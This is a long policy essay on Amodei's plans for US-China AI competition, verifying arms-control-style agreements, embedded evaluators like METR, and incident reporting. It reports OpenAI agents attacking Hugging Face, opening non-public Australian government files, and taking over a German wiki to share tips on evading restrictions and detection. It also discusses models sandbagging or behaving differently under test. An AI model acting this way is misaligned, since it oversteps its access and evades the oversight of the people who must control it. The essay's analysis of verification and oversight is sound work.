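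CAISI's test results support Amodei. DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was much further behind in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. But ChinaTalk thinks agentic coding is where China has copied most and is closest to the frontier, and Kimi K3 briefly led a popular coding ranking in July. Coding is the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement, so if ChinaTalk is right, the American lead is shortest where Amodei most wants room to slow down.

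Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei is too quick to assume that a better model leads to military domination. Drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and China is strong in manufacturing. Amodei would answer that sufficiently powerful AI makes those other strengths much less important. Bauschard then asks why anyone should expect the United States to remain in control of a system that powerful.

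Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, nobody gave her a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. She thinks Americans worry too much about China's other advantages. For example, 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Her criticism also applies to Amodei, who wants the lead to be "as large as possible" and hasn't said how large it must be before he would use it to slow down.

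A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could destroy the supply the American lead depends on.

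## Can an agreement with China be reached and verified?

Amodei expects China to accept stricter limits once the United States is further ahead. Others fear that a growing American lead would alarm Beijing and make agreement harder. If they are right, spending three to five years widening the lead, as he wants, would make a deal less likely afterward.

### Negotiating from a lead

The argument for building a lead first is that it gives the United States leverage. A government signs an agreement when it expects to do better with it than without it. Export controls make China's position without an agreement worse, because it would have to compete with a fraction of America's compute. They also give the United States something to trade, such as chips, chipmaking machines or access to foreign data centres.

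Amodei has also suggested that the controls could make an agreement with China less urgent. At Davos in January 2026, he said that if the United States did not sell China chips, the race would be between companies, which could settle it among themselves. This is true only while Chinese developers are too far behind to matter. Given the current gap, American companies could agree to halt for about a year at most before China caught up.

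Some evidence suggests that Beijing wants to bargain. After President Trump's visit in May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that China was trying to buy time and head off new American tariffs and export controls. Talks have also continued despite tighter controls. President Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington announced its restrictions on rented compute. Xi still called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*.

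It is less clear that China wants what Washington is prepared to sell. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200 chips because it was building its own, although he thought it was probably many years behind. The newest Nvidia chips and the best chipmaking machines would surely tempt Beijing more, but selling them would also shorten the American lead the most.

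Leverage works only if the side that has it is willing to trade. Amodei wants to keep export controls during any talks with China. If they stay whatever China does, Beijing can't win their removal by accepting limits on AI. He could reply that the United States would offer its own restraint instead, since a country that is behind has reason to want the leader to slow down. But if both countries stop where they are, China has to accept being behind, and if the United States waits for China to catch up, it loses the advantage that gave China a reason to negotiate. Trump pointed to a similar problem with nuclear weapons in November, saying it was very hard for anyone with 4,000 of them to offer to give up half, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

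The Cold War provides examples for both sides. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and in the Baruch Plan it offered to give them up once an international authority had controls in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But in 1983 the United States began stationing new medium-range missiles in Europe to counter Soviet ones, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their missiles of that type. The 1987 treaty is the better precedent for Amodei, but the United States got it by giving up its new missiles, and he has not proposed a comparable trade for the chip controls.

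### The security dilemma

When a country arms to protect itself, a rival may see this as preparation for an attack. The rival arms in response, and both end up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can arise even if neither government is aggressive, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions.

Beijing has grounds for doubt. Amodei's 2024 plan sought military superiority for the democracies and hoped for an "eternal 1991". To the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 means the collapse of a party like itself. Bessent's case for staying ahead sounds more defensive. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best protection was for American labs to remain at the frontier. A Chinese official could make a similar argument about American models, because OpenAI's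 agents attacked Hugging Face.

Each side also has reason to worry about the other's armed forces. Frudd also reports that in September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

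A government that expects to be weaker in a few years also has a reason to act now. China could attack Taiwan, as some analysts fear, but it could instead steal models, cut off minerals or start a secret project. China would probably be most tempted while the American lead was growing but not yet decisive, as it would be during the three to five years in Amodei's plan.

So far China's responses have been milder. In October 2025, soon after Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Almost a year later they were still working on American concerns about rare earth shortages, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

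That exchange supports part of the leverage argument, because it shows that Beijing will make concessions to remove an American restriction. But the United States gave up its restriction to undo China's retaliation and got no limit on AI in return. Each new American control also gives China another reason to use its own leverage.

China has also tried to rely less on American technology. Chinese commentators mostly expect further curbs to push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). 中国经济网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, argues that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for the two countries to cooperate. Beijing has an interest in making this argument because it wants the barriers removed. But if China does become self-sufficient, Washington will have little left to offer in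 negotiations.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, partly supports Amodei's order of events. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. China might change its mind if the gap were larger. Amodei could also argue that the security dilemma applies only if Beijing mainly wants to be safe, and that American restraint would help Beijing if it wants to dominate.

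Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows which of these is true, and Chinese officials face the same uncertainty about Washington. Each side could reduce this uncertainty by letting the other see what it is doing. American companies already announce some of their delays, but Beijing cannot confirm that work has stopped.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration held its first round in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led that round. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider negotiations as candid and constructive. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly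 rejecting guardrails at the time.

Later that week Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

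Neither text explains how the channel would work. According to InfoCom, the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify an alert or what information the two sides would share. 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that Bessent did mention AI agents that escape control as one of the main risks.

Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested some answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says news of anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

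Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The United States has no such federal law, and the usual 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 is too long for an attack in progress. The national reporting law that Anthropic wants would therefore make the channel more useful too.

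When a journalist asked whether China's dialogue with the US was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

In September the two sides promised another exchange by November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected it to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also warned against any "illusions about the differences" between the two countries.

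Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, so some exchange did take place on time. Trump announced that they would develop "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or date. When NBC asked what minimum limits he had in mind, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Officials had scheduled a second formal session of the dialogue for the 27th, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that session took place.

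VOA reports that the leaders' most specific understanding, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, appears in no written statement from the talks. The governments have not said which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would check. Checking would be extremely difficult because a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program approved its launch.

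Neither country has had to give up much for any of this. McGuire thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to as much as the relationship allows, though he sees value in each side learning how the other understands the risks. The talks suggest that the two governments can discuss AI while competing, but they are weaker evidence that either would accept a limit it disliked.

### How an inspector would check each promise

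As in nuclear inspections, a country's declarations would have to be correct and complete. But for most limits on development, inspectors would only need to catch a serious violation before the cheating country gained a decisive advantage.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent methods of checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that the methods could eventually work together, but that many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. How much these gaps matter depends on what the countries promise.

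Amodei's first candidate, **a ban on AI help with biological weapons**, contains two promises. The first is that developers will stop their models from helping terrorists. An inspector can test this by sending a model many dangerous requests and counting how often it gives useful answers. If 3,000 varied requests produce none, the inspector can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar requests would succeed. But an attacker who sends 10,000 requests might still get several useful answers, and might try an approach the inspector didn't think of. The test questions are also sensitive, because they show a rival what a country's own experts consider dangerous.

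Governments can already run such tests. CAISI used a similar method for malicious requests in general when it compared DeepSeek with American models. But a passing score means less for a model with published weights, because users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

The second promise is that governments will not use AI in their own weapons programmes. A government could break it by giving a military laboratory an unrestricted copy of a model while showing inspectors the public version. The laboratory would need little computing power to run the model, so counting chips would not expose it. Inspectors would have to look for the weapons programme itself, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system. Both countries could therefore sign this ban easily, but they could verify only the part that covers private developers.

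**Shared tests before release** are easier to check. The two governments would agree on a set of tests, and an inspector would run them or watch the developer run them. The inspector could also record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and use it later to confirm that the developer had released the same model. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer could run the model on its own secure computers instead of handing over a copy.

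A developer could still cheat by training a model on the test questions or by preparing it to perform badly on dangerous tasks when tested. Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test, even if their developers don't intend it. Secret questions and attempts to draw out hidden abilities would help, but no test can prove that an ability is absent. The fingerprint wouldn't help if a company used a dangerous model internally and never released it.

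Even so, the two countries are more ready to check this promise than any other. American and British institutes already test Chinese open-weight models without China's permission, and China can test American ones that are public. The main obstacle to testing closed models is political, because each government would have to let the other's experts use its best systems before they went on sale. Bessent's proposal to exchange good practice would not provide that access.

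To check **a limit on training compute**, an inspector can count chips. At the speed MIRI's researchers assume, a site with 100,000 H100 chips would need about four months to perform 10²⁷ operations, roughly what a frontier model takes to train. An inspector who knows the number of chips and how long they ran can therefore calculate the largest training run the site could have done.

To learn what the chips were doing, the inspector could ask the developer to keep records and save copies of the model during training. The inspector would then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether each one produced the next saved copy. If the developer had faked 10 percent of the record, repeating 20 stretches would give the inspector about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one fake. The checks would have to run on secure computers that both sides trust, because the records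 contain trade secrets.

Cheating is more likely to involve chips that the inspector doesn't know about. The servers in the Supermicro smuggling case were worth enough to buy about 80,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about five months. A single site holding that many chips would draw roughly 100 megawatts, so satellites or electricity records might reveal it, but a developer could spread the chips over several smaller sites. The developer could also claim to be only serving customers. Inspectors could try to check this by measuring the traffic between chips, which is usually much heavier in training. This has become harder, because in the newer stages of training a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

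Export controls both help and hinder this kind of verification. They keep China's total stock of chips smaller, so a hidden fraction of it is less dangerous. But they also encourage smuggling, which leaves chips unrecorded and gives the companies holding them a reason not to declare them. An agreement might need to include an amnesty to get an honest count. Verification would also require inspectors in China's chip factories, because China is making more of its own chips.

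The countries could start with human inspectors and add monitoring devices later, since the AI Futures Project expects the devices to take one or two years to prepare. Each government would also have to be sure that the other's monitoring equipment was not a tool for spying.

**A speed limit on recursive self-improvement** gives an inspector the least to see. To enforce the waiting period Amodei wants, someone would have to decide which new models were strong enough to trigger it, then examine records of who used them and for what. The inspector could interview researchers, compare their work with the access logs and check how the company divided its compute between projects.

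A company could get round this by labelling ordinary research as safety work, which Amodei would probably exempt. Researchers could also copy the new model's suggestions by hand, or use its outputs to train a smaller model that the rule did not cover. A government could run a second research group elsewhere. Some of this work needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so even an accurate count of chips could miss it.

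Embedded evaluators might catch many of these tricks in an American company, where they could talk to staff every day. To verify an agreement the same way, China and the United States would have to give each other's inspectors similar access, and neither has offered to. American regulators have also not yet shown that embedded evaluators can enforce such a wait at home. This promise is the furthest of the four from being verifiable, although Amodei considers it one of the most important.

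Amodei therefore would not pursue agreements in order of how easily inspectors could check them. He starts with biological weapons because neither government wants terrorists to have them, even though part of the ban would have to rest on trust. He prefers rules about abilities and research to a limit on compute, even though inspectors could check a compute limit much more reliably. That preference makes sense at home, where an agency can enter a company and demand documents, but it is harder to defend in an agreement with a rival that may refuse entry.

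### What would settle the question

Tighter controls on rented compute let both sides of the dispute test their predictions. If the leverage argument is right, Chinese developers should fall further behind over the next year or two, and Beijing should start to offer concessions it has so far withheld, such as inspections of data centres or tests of its closed models. The evidence would be especially strong if Chinese negotiators asked for relief from particular controls in exchange.

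If the security dilemma better predicts Beijing's behavior, Beijing is likely to respond to the controls by cutting rare earth supplies again, abandoning the dialogue or hiding more of its AI research. If Beijing offered worse terms as the gap widened, that would be strong evidence against Amodei's order of events. A serious agreement reached while the gap was still small would also be strong evidence against it, since it would show that a longer lead had not been necessary.

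Neither test would be conclusive, because governments act for many other reasons. China might make concessions to protect its exports, or walk out because of Taiwan. The talks continued despite November's restrictions, which slightly supports the case for leverage, but Beijing has not yet had to give up anything important. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and a written text of their guardrails would be more informative than another announcement.

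Preparing for verification is useful whichever side is right. Engineers can develop secure testing sites and chip monitors, and the two governments can agree on what counts as an incident, without slowing American companies or selling chips to China. The AI Futures Project expects this work to take one or two years, which would be most or all of the time that Amodei thought in September might remain before a "country of geniuses" arrived. If the United States waits for a larger lead before starting, it could have a strong bargaining position but no way to verify the agreement it wants.

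## Do a coalition and national laws do the work of an international agency?

If the United States and China never agree on an international agency, some of its work could still get done. Each of the five functions it might serve has a substitute that is already operating or that Anthropic has proposed. The table shows how much of each function the substitute covers.

| Function | Substitute | Whom it binds | What it misses |
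|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | International AI Safety Report; UN scientific panel | Nobody | Evidence that companies keep private |
| Common standards | Network of national AI institutes; EU code of practice; matching laws in the coalition (proposed) | Companies that sign the code or sell in a member's market | Developers that stay out of those markets |
| Verification | Embedded evaluators | Companies that volunteer, or all American frontier companies if Congress acts | Chinese developers |
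| Enforcement | Chip export controls; power to block models (proposed) | Chip sellers; developers within reach of American law | The US government itself |
| Sharing benefits | Coalition membership (proposed) | Nobody yet | Countries that don't meet the coalition's standards |

### Shared facts and shared tests

Scientific assessment is the function that least needs an international agency, because a new agency could hardly assemble a better group of authors than the International AI Safety Report already has. Governments commissioned the report after their first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and roughly 30 countries, including China, nominate advisers.

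It might get them better evidence, because much of the relevant information is inside the companies. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026 analysing Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, so experts who relied on that report would have underestimated it too.

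On standards, a network of national AI safety institutes formed in November 2024. Its ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Australia, compare testing methods and run joint tests. The network can't make a company do anything, and China isn't a member.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it would sign. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds any company that offers such models in the EU, wherever it is based. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act. The Act also applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU, so a regional law can bind a rival country's companies without a treaty, but only for the models they offer there.

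An agency or a coalition writing international standards today would face the problem that Cotra (2026) describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that the model learned to pass it in training. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute.

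### Embedded evaluators in operation

Anthropic has gone furthest on verification. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that when Amodei announced the scheme in September, he promised evaluators the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams and the right to publish without the company's editorial control.

By mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off-limits to them. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that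 the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

Only METR has this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest one carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in that tier with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

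These terms followed hard bargaining. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

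METR's November study previews how such access could work, though Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, says the study began well before the embedded scheme and is separate from it. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal.

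McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster and that the information was commercially sensitive. The first reason is a serious one for a company that wants to slow frontier AI development, but outsiders can't tell which reason led to a given redaction.

An international inspectorate would also keep secrets. The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, and under standard safeguards agreements a state can reject a proposed inspector. But IAEA inspectors work for an organisation of governments whose board can act on what they find, while METR has no such body above it. An American regulator that received METR's full report could act on it within the United States, though other governments would still need an agreement with Washington to learn its contents.

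METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey of how staff used the models. In November, METR reviewed the next report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR could not require Anthropic to act on either review.

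Evaluators have had a harder time at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days there investigating the Hugging Face attack. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they also said they had worried that the report might deter companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back, though even the IAEA can lose access, as it did when North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002.

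The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI executives signed in late September, was supposed to spread outside evaluation across the industry. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Trump calls the one-page accord "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but it doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

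That vagueness already matters. In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors and presented them as fulfilling the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, though he concedes that it plausibly satisfies the accord. A company can therefore keep the industry's common commitment while giving evaluators much less access than Anthropic gives METR. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic hasn't provided the full access it promised.

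### Stopping a developer and sharing the gains

The two forms of enforcement in Anthropic's programme apply to different companies. Export controls restrain Chinese developers but don't stop a reckless American one. The power to block models would stop an American developer, but it doesn't exist yet. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* argues that an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but that getting enough votes to override a presidential veto might mean weakening the rules until they were not especially useful. According to the plan, smaller measures have better prospects, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress.

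If Congress did create the power, it would be stronger than anything an international agency is likely to have. A regulator in Washington could order a company in San Francisco to withdraw a model and get a court to enforce the order. An agency modelled on the IAEA would depend on the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. National enforcement is clearly the better way to regulate American companies, if the American government wants to use it. When it doesn't, other countries can exclude an American company's products from their markets, but they can't halt its training runs or shut down the agents it operates in California.

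The coalition's offer to share benefits is the vaguest substitute of the five. Amodei has not said how much members would get, or who would decide. Members would also depend on American export policy, and the June order that cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models did not exempt allies. A government weighing Amodei's offer would want protection against another such order.

### The intrusion into an Australian government portal

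The OpenAI agent opened the non-public files on the Australian government's portal in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later, and told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after finding out.

**California's SB 53** would probably not have required any report. The law's critical safety incidents fall into four groups:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
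- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Opening government files injures nobody, so the incident would count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in that way. If it did count, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it after finding out, so a report on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August. The report would also have gone to California's emergency office. SB 53 lets the office pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

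A coalition standard could have done better, depending on how members wrote it. Anthropic's June framework has the same 15-day deadline as SB 53, and its examples of critical incidents are also about catastrophic risk. In November Amodei went further and asked for public disclosure of serious incidents. That would have informed the Australian government if breaking into a government portal counted as serious.

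Australia is a likely member of the coalition and already belongs to the network of institutes. Its parliament could require any company that sells AI there to tell the government promptly when one of the company's systems enters Australian computers without permission. OpenAI would risk losing its Australian business if it ignored the law. Australia could pass and enforce such a law without an international agency, or even a coalition.

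**An international reporting duty** has a good precedent in nuclear safety. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a government to notify "forthwith" any country that an accident could affect, directly or through the IAEA. Under an equivalent for AI, the United States would have had to warn Australia as soon as it knew. But the US government could only pass on what OpenAI had told it, so the treaty would also need a national law requiring AI companies to report to their government.

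For Australia, then, an international duty to warn would add little to good domestic law. It would add much more for a country outside the coalition whose market is too small for OpenAI to care about losing. There might be no one obliged to warn that country, even though an agent could enter its government's computers just as easily.

Relying on goodwill would be risky. Nolan reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, turning it into a message board for tips on evading restrictions and detection.

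No reporting rule would have helped between June and August, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Noticing sooner takes better monitoring of agents' activity, which is where an embedded evaluator with access to the logs might have helped most.

### A programme that depends on Washington

Most of these substitutes rely on the US government to write the laws, enforce the export controls and lead the coalition, and Anthropic has been in open conflict with that government.

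In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, insisting on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Together, the rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies.

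Amodei answered that he supports using AI to defend democracies, but that mass surveillance would undermine democratic values and today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. This fits his January warning that democracies could abuse AI too. It fits less well with a coalition that has no body to judge whether the United States still qualifies. His proposals would also give new powers over AI companies to a government that had just punished one for refusing its terms. Anthropic's framework suggests a partial safeguard, which is that a regulator should need a court's approval for each penalty.

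The administration has also licensed sales to China of chips that Anthropic wanted it to withhold, and the company has responded by turning to Congress. According to thezvi, Amodei's November essay backs adding three chip bills (MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security) to the annual defence bill. A president would find it harder to trade away controls written into statute, and presidents rarely veto the defence bill. 80,000 Hours thinks majorities in both parties probably support stronger export controls. This is a sensible response to an unreliable president, though it won't help if Congress changes its mind too.

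Whether Anthropic's fundraising is consistent with its policy positions is a separate question. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it. But he thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without the region's capital, and that a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's funding round that September.

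Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it control of AI infrastructure. An investor without special rights gets a financial return, whereas a state that hosts huge data centres could seize them. He has kept to this distinction, and in January 2026 he ranked non-democratic countries that host large data centres among the most likely to abuse AI. The distinction is real, and the investments don't contradict his policy on chips. But he conceded in the memo that investors can gain influence over a company that hopes for more of their money. The coalition is supposed to require countries to meet political standards before they share in AI's benefits, but Qatar gained a share by investing.

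### Karpf's objection

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argues that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves and that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

Karpf concentrates on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if Anthropic pays them that much, they depend on the company they are judging, and if they earn a fifth as much for similar work, they will eventually apply for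 jobs there. He expects a relationship like that between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its misleading accounts.

The way METR is funded addresses part of this problem. Its money comes from donations, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. That leaves the gap in salaries, which also exists in banking. To address it there, American law bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave, from taking a job at a bank they supervised. Congress could easily extend the same rule to AI evaluators.

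Karpf's broader charge, that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, was already too strong in September, because three months earlier Anthropic had proposed a regulator that could block its models. The November essay makes it even harder to defend. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Karpf could still object that Anthropic drafted the rules it wants Congress to adopt. He mentions an alternative from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm their products cause. Her approach would not require Anthropic's help or a new law. But it would mostly punish companies after the harm had happened, and Amodei's main worry is a disaster that nobody could undo.

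Amodei has not answered the part of Karpf's objection that concerns the present. Until Congress acts, Anthropic decides who evaluates its models, what the evaluators may see, and how long to wait before training its next model. Karpf cites the blogger SE Gyges, who points out that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. Amodei's proposed law would change that for companies within reach of American courts, but foreign governments would still have to rely on Washington's account of what the evaluators found.
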